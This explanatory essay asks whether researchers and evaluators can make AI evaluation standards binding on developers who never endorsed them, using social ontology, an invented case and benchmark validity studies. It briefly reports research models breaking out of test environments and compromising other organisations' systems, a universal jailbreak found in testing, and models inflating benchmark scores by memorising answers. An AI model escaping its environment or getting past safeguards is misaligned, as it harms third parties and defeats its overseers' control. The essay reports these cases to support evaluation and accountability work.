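# Can outside communities make evaluation standards for AI models binding without the developers' endorsement?

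## What an evaluation standard is, and four things that "binding" can mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. An evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what such a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The results matter to people far outside the company that built the model, and researchers, auditors and users have begun to publish statements of what an adequate evaluation requires, such as enough time, enough access to the model, and testers with no financial tie to the company. Such a statement is an evaluation standard. People in the field disagree about whether a standard can bind a company that never agreed to it.

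In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It covers embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Two months later OpenAI started its own embedded programme and, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), told reporters that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Both sides could be right, because the letter may not be a standard in the sense OpenAI had in mind.

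### How evaluations work and what rests on them

Testers usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as help someone hack a company. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures instead of the model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

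The methods vary a lot in how long they take. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes those that the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was using in 2024. In the quickest, a second AI model grades the tested model's answers to a set of questions, using marking guides that experts wrote. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer job, such as finding a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The Institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and that full red-teaming and uplift studies could take several weeks.

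None of these methods measures a model's ability directly. The score also depends on the harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test, and on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's abilities. A low score may therefore mean a weak model or a hurried test. The Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most a determined user would achieve.

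The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, tests it in-house. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records a workshop that year at which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The usual remedy is third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer such as METR, which studies how far models can work autonomously, or SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Government institutes like the British one also test models, often before release. All of these outsiders need the developer's cooperation to get access to an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own association, distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's tests, those who apply their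 own methods, and those who only add expertise or staff to the internal team.

Developers use evaluation results to decide what protections a model needs and whether and when to release it. In the scheme the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer's internal team first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other people read the results in a "system card", the report that often accompanies a new model.

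The developer decides whether to release a model, even when an outside tester hasn't finished testing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described such a case in April 2026. The AI Security Institute had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards on all kinds of requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. OpenAI released the model, although the Institute never got to test the final configuration properly.

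Even a well-run evaluation does not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute thought in 2024 that the science was too young for that, and researchers who spoke to NPR in 2026 still doubted that results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. A developer that meets every evaluation standard has shown only that its model was tested fairly.

### Kinds of standard

Some standards cover the conditions of testing, such as how long testers have, what they can see and who pays them. Time is a common complaint. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive customer data. They would also rule out evaluators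 that a frontier company owns or governs, and any payment that depends on the findings. AEF-1, the Forum's December 2025 standard, also covers testing conditions. Such conditions can be very loose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for developers expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

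Measurement standards cover the tasks and the scoring. Anyone who builds an evaluation under the UK Government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* must show that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one sample, must run the evaluation on a frontier model and check the logs for faults, and must write software tests for any custom scorer. Without such checks, models might appear harmless only because a broken tool made the task impossible. A technical specification on AI quality from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, is much less concrete. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, it offers guidelines but leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because these vary from system to system.

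Reporting standards cover what readers learn after an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that a report include six kinds of context: who the auditors were, what they set out to cover, their methods, their resources and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and what review the work received.

A threshold for action specifies what a developer must do if a model has a certain capability, such as add a safeguard or hold the release. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and a developer could accept every rule about fair testing and still reject somebody else's threshold. The question of whether outsiders can bind developers to an evaluation standard is mainly about conditions, measurement and reporting, because these determine whether a test was adequate.

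### Four senses of "binding"

Outside communities here are researchers, evaluators, auditors and users whom the developer does not control. When they argue with developers over whether a standard is "binding", the word can mean at least four things.

1. A standard is *binding by definition* if it settles whether something counts as an evaluation of a given kind.
2. It is *binding as a reason* if the developer ought to comply, whether or not anyone can make it.
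3. It is *binding in practice* if non-compliance costs the developer something it cares about, such as sales, reputation or publication.
4. It is *binding in law* if a court or regulator can enforce it.

In the following invented case, whether a rule binds a developer depends on which of these senses is meant. Suppose several hundred researchers and evaluators adopt a rule that an outside test of a frontier model counts as an "open evaluation" only if the testers publish their full methods, including the tasks, scoring rules and harness. Corvane, a developer, never signed it. Corvane offers Lowfield, an evaluator, two weeks with an unreleased model under a contract that forbids Lowfield from publishing its methods. Lowfield wants the access and agrees. It runs its tests and publishes a two-page summary of the scores, which Corvane quotes in its system card.

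A community can make a standard binding by definition without the developer's endorsement. The community that coined the label "open evaluation" decides what it covers, so Lowfield's work was not an open evaluation, whether or not Corvane agrees. Philosophers call a rule that creates the status it describes a constitutive rule. The community gains rather little from this, though, because it controls only its own label. Corvane can still write "independently tested" in the system card, and many readers won't notice the difference.

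If "binding" means giving Corvane a good reason to comply, the rule is roughly half binding. Nobody can interpret a score without knowing a fair amount about the tasks and the harness behind it, so Corvane ought to let Lowfield describe them even if no community had written a rule. Publication "in full" is harder to defend. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. Some methods for testing biological risks are too dangerous to publish at all. SecureBio, whose published principles expand on AEF-1, discloses which evaluations it ran and with what tools and settings, but it keeps one set of tasks entirely private and withholds hazardous material. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio's limits are about right, Corvane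 has good reason to follow a weaker rule than the one the community wrote, but its blanket ban still goes too far.

In practice, the answer is no. Corvane wanted an outside result it could quote, and it got one. If Lowfield had refused, Corvane might have found another willing evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. If he is right, a real case would probably end the same way as this invented one.

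The community's rule is not legally binding either, and the law works against it, because a court would ordinarily enforce the contract that requires Lowfield to keep quiet. If Lowfield had also pledged to follow the community's rule, it would have made two incompatible promises, and the court would enforce only the contract. Real evaluators seem to worry about this kind of problem. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and want evaluators to be protected against retaliatory lawsuits.

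The answers can also change independently. If every qualified evaluator turns down contracts like Corvane's, and Corvane's largest customers won't buy a model without an outside test, the rule becomes binding in practice, although no court would enforce it. If a legislature copies the rule into a statute with a trivial fine, and Corvane pays the fine at every launch, the rule binds in law but hardly at all in practice, and it is no better a rule than before. Corvane could also write the rule into its contract with Lowfield. That would be developer endorsement, meaning explicit acceptance by signature, contract or published policy, and Lowfield could then sue over a breach even without a statute.

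### Who issues standards, and who is supposed to obey them

Several sorts of body now publish standards for AI evaluation, or documents on the way to becoming standards.

- Developers' associations: the Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices and, in its August 2025 report, declined to call them prescribed standards, "especially as they do not exist at this time". A month later, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it recommended that an American draft standard draw on those same practices.
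- Evaluators' associations: the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators.
- Government institutes: ten members, among them the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, stand behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which offers guidance to third-party evaluators.
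- Formal standards organisations: ISO and IEC develop standards through national member bodies. NIST, the American government's standards agency, proposed to write a first draft on AI testing for that process and expects no more say over the final text than a typical contributor.
- Legislatures: the European Union has its AI Act, and the office that oversees the Act has held a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators need to be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

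There are four competing positions on which of these bodies, if any, can bind a developer that has not agreed. The first is that recognition by an outside community is enough, because a standard is the test of adequacy if the people who run, read and rely on evaluations treat it as the test. This is chiefly a claim about binding by definition. The second is that a standard binds only so far as following it yields good evidence about the model, whoever wrote it, which is binding as a reason. The third is that developers must accept a standard before it binds them. This chiefly concerns binding in practice, since the developer holds the model and can refuse access to it, although acceptance by contract would also involve binding in law. The fourth is that only public authority can bind developers, which is a claim about binding in law. Kokotajlo leans this way when he argues that the balance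 of power will change only with legal mandates for outside evaluations and for how extensive they should be.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. A person can consistently believe that the community decides what an open evaluation is and that Corvane has broken no law. The positions conflict when their supporters make claims that don't follow from their own sense of "binding", such as that a developer will eventually lose its customers because of a community's definition, or that a developer has no reason to comply without a statute.

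## The view that recognition by an outside community is enough

Many things exist only because people treat them as existing. A banknote works as money because shopkeepers accept it, expecting that others will too. On the recognition view, evaluation standards work in much the same way, and a developer's refusal to sign up doesn't make them any less binding. The best case for this view comes from social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what money, marriages and borders are and what keeps them in existence.

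### Rules that make new acts possible

Frank Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, traces the starting point to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1955 distinguished rules of thumb from rules that define a practice. A rule of thumb sums up past decisions. A doctor who has often had to decide whether to tell dying patients the truth might settle on a policy, but patients would ask her for the truth even if she had none. Baseball's rules define a practice, because without them someone could run between two bags but could not steal a base.

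The difference affects who may make exceptions. The doctor may drop her policy when it seems wrong for a particular patient, but a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be better for everyone this time misunderstands how the rules of baseball work.

John Searle, whose theory is still the main point of reference in this field, expressed the idea as a formula: "X counts as Y in context C". In his stock example, X is a banknote from the US government's printing bureau, Y is money, and C is the United States. Rules of this form are constitutive, whereas regulative rules, such as "drive on the right", govern something that people could do anyway. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create facts such as that a piece of paper is money.

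In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle defines a "status function" as a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Money has such a function, whereas a screwdriver can turn screws because of its shape. A status usually carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. A president, for example, may veto legislation and has obligations that other citizens lack.

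Recognition of this kind doesn't require approval. A tenant who thinks nobody should own land may still pay the landlord and call a stranger who moves in a trespasser. Grudging acceptance sustains an institution about as well as enthusiastic acceptance does, so a developer may recognise a standard it resents. A company that insists on the word "independent" in its system card evidently thinks the word matters to readers, whatever it thinks of evaluators' conditions for using it.

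### Applying the formula to an AI evaluation

In the invented case from the previous section, the evaluator Lowfield tested a model for the developer Corvane under a contract that forbade Lowfield to publish its methods. Suppose people disagree about whether the work counts as an "independent evaluation". Searle's formula would apply as follows.

- *X* is what receives the status: a set of tests on a named model, by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs, for a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has similar conditions for embedded evaluators.
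- *Y* is the status, "independent evaluation".
- *C* is the context, here public claims about frontier models in system cards, research papers and sales documents. Corvane's engineers can call the tests whatever they like in private.
- *The group whose recognition matters* consists of the evaluators who run such tests, the researchers and journalists who read the results, and the customers and officials who rely on them.

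Which group does the recognizing matters most. A few hundred evaluators can agree among themselves on what counts as an independent evaluation. But that status is meant to let other people trust a result without repeating the test, and it can't do that unless those people also know and accept the conditions for it.

The formula also needs an account of what follows from the status, since people would have little reason to argue over a label that had no consequences. Roversi (2021, *In defence of constitutive rules*) credits Hindriks with an "XYZ" version, in which X counts as Y and Y implies a further consequence Z. For an independent evaluation, Z might include Corvane's right to cite the result as outside confirmation, Lowfield's duty to disclose who paid, and a reader's right to demand a correction if Corvane turns out to have edited the findings.

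Lowfield's work may well meet these conditions for independence, even though it wasn't an "open evaluation". To judge whether a test was adequate, a reader would need to know which status the developer is claiming.

### The offside argument

The case for the recognition view can now take the form of an argument.

1. A footballer is offside if he is in a certain position under the rules that people recognise as governing the match. His opinion of the rule makes no difference, and neither do his intentions.
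2. "Adequate evaluation" is a status of the same kind. A test has it if the test meets the conditions that the relevant group recognises.
3. The relevant group consists of the people who run, read and rely on evaluations. A developer may belong to the group, but it has no veto.
4. Therefore a developer's rejection of the standard, or its sincere belief that it tested well enough, does not decide whether its test counts as an adequate evaluation.

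The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise about football looks true, but the comparison between "offside" and "adequate" is much weaker. Nobody can be offside without the rules of a game, but a test can be good or bad at finding out what a model can do even if no community has written any rules. Whether it would detect a model's ability to help a hacker depends on the tasks, the harness and the time available, and a community's recognition can't improve any of these.

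Rawls's distinction helps to show why the offside argument is much stronger for "independent" than for "adequate". A rule that testers need at least six weeks is probably a rule of thumb, a summary of what evaluators have learned about rushed tests. A developer who shows that two weeks were enough for a small update to a familiar model has made a fair point. A rule against paying evaluators according to their findings looks more like a rule of a practice. An evaluator who earns a bonus for favorable findings isn't independent, however honest she is, and it would be odd to reply that this particular bonus did no harm.

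It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. Developers run many evaluations and rely on the results to decide whether to release a model, so it isn't obvious why their views should count for less than a journalist's. The best reason is probably that the label exists to let outsiders trust a result without trusting the developer. If developers could veto the conditions, they could give the label to any test they liked, and outsiders would learn nothing from it. This is a reason to deny developers a veto but not to ignore them, especially when they know more than anyone else about how their models behave under test.

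### "We aren't playing"

A spectator who wanders behind the last defender isn't offside, because she isn't playing in the match. Corvane could likewise argue that it can't have broken the community's standard, because it never joined the practice.

The reply depends on what it takes to be a participant. In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero argues that people who break the constitutive rules of a game are usually still playing it. He cites Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher who is generally agreed to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career. If rule-breakers weren't playing, Perry never pitched in a baseball game, and his teammates never played in one with him. Even in chess, under the rules he cites, a player loses after a third violation, which would make no sense if the first had already ended the game.

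On this account, Corvane joins the practice when it writes "independently evaluated" in a system card. If the test doesn't meet the recognised conditions, Corvane has broken the rules of the practice, and other participants can hold that against it. Corvane doesn't need to have signed up to those conditions, because it chose to claim the status.

This reply works only against developers that claim the status. If Corvane publishes no outside results, or refers vaguely to "external feedback", it has done nothing that the rule covers. Perhaps it ought to have arranged an independent evaluation, but the rule doesn't require that, just as the offside rule doesn't require anyone to play football. Football may also be a misleading comparison, because players choose to join a match. Some philosophers, such as Margaret Gilbert with her theory of joint commitment, would look for the source of the players'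 obligations in that choice.

A developer can also take part and argue that the rules are bad. Critics have objected that Searle's theory can't make sense of dissenters, since it makes institutions depend on collective acceptance. Flynn replies in *A Realer Institutional Reality* that institutions often also rest on a collective belief that the facts they create are justified. A dissenter can reject that belief while admitting that the institution exists. This seems right about evaluation standards, but it makes the recognition view harder to defend. If evaluators recognise a condition because they believe it makes results more trustworthy, a developer can ask whether it does, and the evaluators' agreement won't settle that question.

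### "Counts as" is only grammar

Morin's *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules* points out that almost any rule can be put into the "counts as" formula. "Drive on the right" becomes "not driving on the right counts as an infraction", and the rules of chess can likewise be rewritten as plain instructions for moving the pieces. So a community that announces "a test shorter than six weeks counts as inadequate" may just be telling developers to allow six weeks. Rewriting that instruction as a definition doesn't give developers a reason to obey it if they had none before.

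Others have also questioned the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that all rules both define and regulate, so that a rule about clocking in at eight helps to make a workplace an industrial bureaucracy. Hindriks replies that an industrial bureaucracy as such is not a status with rights and duties attached, so Searle's distinction survives in a narrow sense. But he concedes in *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* that the difference is linguistic, in that regulative rules mention rights and duties explicitly while constitutive rules leave them implicit. Brian Epstein wants to drop the term "constitutive rules" altogether. In a passage that Roversi quotes, he objects that they "are neither constitutive nor are they rules".

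Morin thinks that a rule gets its power from spreading through a population. If he decides that the top-left key of his keyboard is called Jacqueline, he has made a well-formed constitutive rule, but it has no effect because nobody else takes it seriously. Searle agrees on this point. In later work that Morin quotes, Searle writes that people get away with creating an institution "to the extent that we can get other people to accept it".

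Supporters of the recognition view should probably accept the whole objection. They don't need the grammar of a definition to make the standard binding, provided that the recognition is real. But their claim is then empirical rather than philosophical. Somebody has to find out whether readers and customers actually treat the conditions as the test, and a well-drafted definition is no evidence that they do.

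Roversi's defence of constitutive rules rescues a bit more than this. He imagines a student who has failed a philosophy exam and asks his professor for a week or two of private teaching. The professor says that he has already done everything his job formally requires, and the student retorts, "But you are a professor!" Roversi thinks the retort makes sense because it appeals to the purpose of being a professor, which a list of duties would leave out. Critics could make a similar complaint to Lowfield if it satisfied every written condition of independence while half of its staff were applying for jobs at Corvane. "But you call yourselves independent!" would be a fair complaint even before anyone had written a rule about job applications.

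### Anyone can declare a standard

If one community can define an adequate evaluation, so can its rivals, and a developer can then quote whichever definition suits it. Declaring a standard is easy. For example, AIQA, a commercial firm that rates how well companies govern their use of AI, announced the "Chicago Principles" in a press release of 28 May, *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026). Under these principles, outside assurance deserves trust if it is independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable.

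These principles cover ratings of companies' AI governance, not tests of models, but they resemble evaluation standards in form. For instance, the auditability principle requires enough documentation for a qualified outsider to reproduce the conclusion. AIQA claimed that no public standard had previously defined what makes such assurance credible. Five months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had issued AEF-1 for the related activity of testing models.

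AIQA sells ratings, so it has a commercial interest in how people define a trustworthy rating. Its chairman, James Malackowski, denied that the principles were a "competitive moat" and said that they should apply to competitors too, and AIQA makes no proprietary claim to them. AIQA could be sincere in all of this, and the principles could be sensible, without anyone outside the firm recognising them. The announcement includes praise from a retired federal judge but no mention of any other rating firm, regulator or insurer adopting the principles.

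The usual reply is that declaring a standard is different from having it recognised. García-Carpintero takes from Rawls a distinction between the blueprint of a practice, which anyone can draw up, and a practice that is in force. Donohue (2020) argues in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity* that a social obligation exists when people share an idea of what someone must do and are disposed to check for compliance and punish failure, even if only with a disapproving look. By this test, the Chicago Principles are in force if people would notice and complain when a rating firm ignored them. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone would, though a standard can take years to gain recognition.

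This deals with standards that nobody follows, but it doesn't help much if two standards each have a real following. Evaluators might recognise one set of conditions for independence while insurers recognise a looser one, and Searle's formula allows both because the context C differs. Carrying the ball is legal in rugby and a foul in football, which causes no confusion because spectators know which game they are watching. But the reader of a system card sees only "independently evaluated", without being told whose standard the developer meant. A developer can therefore meet the looser standard and let readers assume it met the stricter one.

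### When recognition costs a developer money

Hindriks and the philosopher Francesco Guala, whose theories Larue discusses among the main competitors to Searle's, pay more attention to incentives. They treat an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium, meaning that each person has an incentive to follow the rules as long as others do. Driving on the right is a simple example, since nobody gains by being the only driver on the left. Roversi describes their account as reducing constitutive rules to ordinary regulative rules plus some terminology. The term "independent evaluation" would then be a convenient name for a set of conditions and for what people do when a test meets them.

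A small invented model shows what this implies for a developer. Complying with a standard costs the developer *c*, through staff time, access for testers and delay. A share *p* of its buyers, measured by what they spend, recognises the standard and would reject a model that doesn't meet it. If every buyer rejected the model, the developer would lose *v*. It expects to lose *p* times *v* by refusing, so a developer that cares only about money complies when

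*p* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $30 million and *v* is $100 million, so the threshold is *p* = 30/100 = 0.3. If a fifth of buyers recognise the standard, refusing costs the developer $20 million, which is less than *c*, so it refuses. If two-fifths do, refusing costs $40 million, so it complies. The developer's opinion of the standard doesn't affect the calculation, so a standard can bind in practice without the developer's endorsement.

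The result depends heavily on the numbers, as some variations show.

| Invented case | *c* | *v* | Share of buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 100 | more than 0.3 |
| Only half of the buyers who recognise the standard would really leave | 30 | 100 | more than 0.6 |
| Compliance also delays the launch, at a further cost of 50 | 80 | 100 | more than 0.8 |
| Competing developers refuse too, so few buyers have anywhere to go | 30 | 25 | no share is enough |

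The last case is the most worrying for outside communities. If every frontier developer ignores the standard, a customer who wants a frontier model has to buy one that doesn't comply. Even with universal recognition, a developer would then lose only 25 by not complying, which is less than the 30 it saves. The third case also matters because a proper test might find a problem that the developer would have to fix before release, so *c* would be highest for the developers with the most to hide.

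So far *p* has been fixed, but buyers respond to developers and to one another. If no developer complies, a buyer who insists on the standard has to go without a frontier model. Hardly anyone insists, so *p* stays close to zero and no developer has a financial reason to change. If every developer complies, a buyer who insists gives up almost nothing, so *p* can stay high, and any developer that stopped complying would lose sales to the others. Both situations are equilibria in Hindriks and Guala's sense.

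A published standard can help move a market from one to the other. It gives buyers a phrase to put in their contracts and some reason to expect that other buyers will use it too. In the starting case, a rise in *p* from 0.05 to 0.25 would have no visible effect, but a further rise to 0.35 would change the developer's decision. Once *p* is at 0.25, one customer with a tenth of the spending could therefore be enough. But most evaluators and researchers are not large buyers of AI models, so their recognition raises *p* only to the extent that customers listen to them.

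### Does recognition give a developer a moral reason to comply?

A developer might have a reason to follow a recognised standard even if refusing would have no consequences for it. Searle thought that institutions could give people reasons that don't depend on what they want, and The New York Review of Books lists these "desire-independent" reasons among his four central concepts. Someone who has promised to repay a loan has a reason to repay it even if she would rather keep the money. Unlike the borrower, however, Corvane has not promised anything.

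Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, offers a theory that doesn't require a promise. She asks when people's acceptance of a norm is enough to create a moral obligation to follow it. Often something else explains the obligation. For example, traffic rules protect people from harm, and a person who dodges taxes takes advantage of those who pay. But sometimes no such explanation applies. When Valentini, who is Italian, lived in Britain, she felt obliged to queue for the bus out of respect for the locals' commitment to queuing, not because she thought skipping the queue would be unfair.

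She explains this with the agency-respect principle, which holds that people have an obligation to respect other people's commitments if those commitments are authentic, morally permissible and not too burdensome to respect. The obligation is *pro tanto*, meaning that stronger considerations can override it. Norms matter morally because they express their supporters' commitments, so a norm can oblige a newcomer who never agreed to it, as the recognition view requires.

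For the evaluators' standard to benefit from this, it must first be a norm in Valentini's sense, which means that enough people must publicly believe in it and robustly intend it to guide behaviour. She remarks that there would probably be no queuing norm if people dropped their commitment to it whenever they were at the back. Lowfield would fail a similar test if it pledged to run open evaluations and then signed Corvane's secrecy clause to get access. If members of a community regularly did this, their published standard might not be a norm.

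Suppose the commitment is robust. The evaluators presumably hold it authentically, since nobody forced it on them. Most of its content is permissible, although a demand to publish hazardous biological methods would not be. The burden on Corvane is harder to judge. Describing the tasks and the harness takes a large company little effort, but full publication might spoil the tests for future use. Corvane would then have some moral reason to allow the description, apart from whether openness improves the evidence.

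This reason might not be very strong. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, complains that Valentini's principle generates "strikingly weak" requirements when she applies it to the law, and the requirements it generates for an informal standard for AI tests are presumably no stronger. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that there is a basic duty to honour other people's convictions at all. Valentini's principle also applies to Corvane's staff, who may be sincerely committed to confidentiality, and it doesn't give the evaluators' commitments more weight just because they are outsiders.

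Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, mentions soccer's offside rule among the many norms that Valentini's principle is meant to cover, and questions the value of looking for one principle behind them all. That doubt seems fair in the case of offside. A referee who gives a free kick for offside doesn't have to show that the striker disrespected anybody's commitments. The rule can be binding by definition without any moral theory, which doesn't weaken the offside argument but does mean that it doesn't establish a moral obligation.

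Another published objection is that Valentini leaves out norms that are standards of excellence. These norms describe what makes someone a good teacher or a good president, and people can meet them to different degrees. Her examples concern what people can demand of one another, such as waiting in line or leaving other people's property alone. Respect for other people's commitments may explain why it's wrong to jump a queue, but it's a strange explanation of why a teacher should be clear. Valentini has since replied to her critics, discussing the broader question of whether social norms have mainly moral force or force of some other kind.

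Evaluation standards seem to contain both types. Readers can demand a ban on removing unfavourable findings, because a developer that removes them is deceiving people. Conditions about time, access and effort mostly describe a good evaluation, and tests can satisfy them to different degrees. A developer that gives its testers ten days instead of thirty will probably get a worse test. To show that the developer also did something wrong, a critic would need to establish who relied on the result and what the extra twenty days would have revealed, and recognition alone can't establish either.

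## The view that a standard binds only if it yields good evidence

On the evidence view, the only questions that matter are factual ones, such as what another twenty days of testing would reveal about a model. A vote among evaluators can't answer them. A developer that calls its model safe owes people evidence for the claim, and it ought to follow an evaluation standard only so far as doing so produces that evidence. It doesn't matter whether outsiders recognize the standard or developers endorse it. Even if everyone in the field agreed that a ten-minute quiz was an adequate test for bioweapons risk, the quiz would be no better at detecting the risk.

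Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, offers three questions to ask about any claim about an AI system: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Corvane, the invented developer from the earlier sections, might claim that its model can't give hackers serious help, and cite a low score on a set of short security puzzles. Corvane would need evidence that a model that does badly on the puzzles would also be bad at helping hackers.

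On this view, a standard binds by giving developers a reason to follow it, and in one respect the view applies more widely than the recognition view. A developer can avoid a community's rule about "independent evaluations" by never using the phrase, but it can't avoid the need for evidence as easily. Even if it says nothing about safety, a developer that releases a model to the public is acting as if the model were safe enough to release.

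### Construct validity, external validity and reproducibility

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers want to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers, a weakness of language models, so the score is an imperfect measure of general mathematical ability.

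One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). The second condition is probably harder to meet when testing AI models, since newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

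A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. Chowdhury and Kumar's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that had impressive results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In hands-on trials, Devin performed unevenly and got stuck in slow, error-prone loops when problems became complex.

A result is reproducible if other people who repeat the test get roughly the same answer. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, on the first attempt using a programming tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes less successful attempts by a user who tried the same model in the ordinary chat interface and suspected that OpenAI had given it more time, as well as tools. The problems can differ too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1,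 old)*, a page from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, distinguishes a set of 180 problems from a later set of 290. Two people could therefore honestly report quite different FrontierMath scores for the same model.

Sometimes outsiders can't repeat a test. In 2026 several developers disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the developers for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified what happened.

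### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also checked how well published benchmarks meet these criteria. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was for, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators claimed.

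About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest would have trouble telling a small real difference between two models from chance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity.

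These figures describe what the articles reported, and a benchmark can measure something well even if its creators never argue that it does. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and on the 46 articles that two people reviewed separately, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all 445 articles, even though every one had passed peer review at a leading conference, which is about the most formal recognition a research community gives.

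They call GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They do so although models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones had leaked into their training data. They are more doubtful about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning. Whether GSM8K is an adequate test therefore depends on what it is used to measure.

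### Three benchmarks that needed correcting

The original SWE-bench (2023) took its problems from real issues in 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a description of an issue and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. Many of these tests turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new set as more reliable, and described software engineering as a key part of one risk level in the company's safety framework. Other developers adopted the benchmark too, so it had both recognition and endorsement.

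In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

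The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model could score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce original fixes or the wording of problems from memory.

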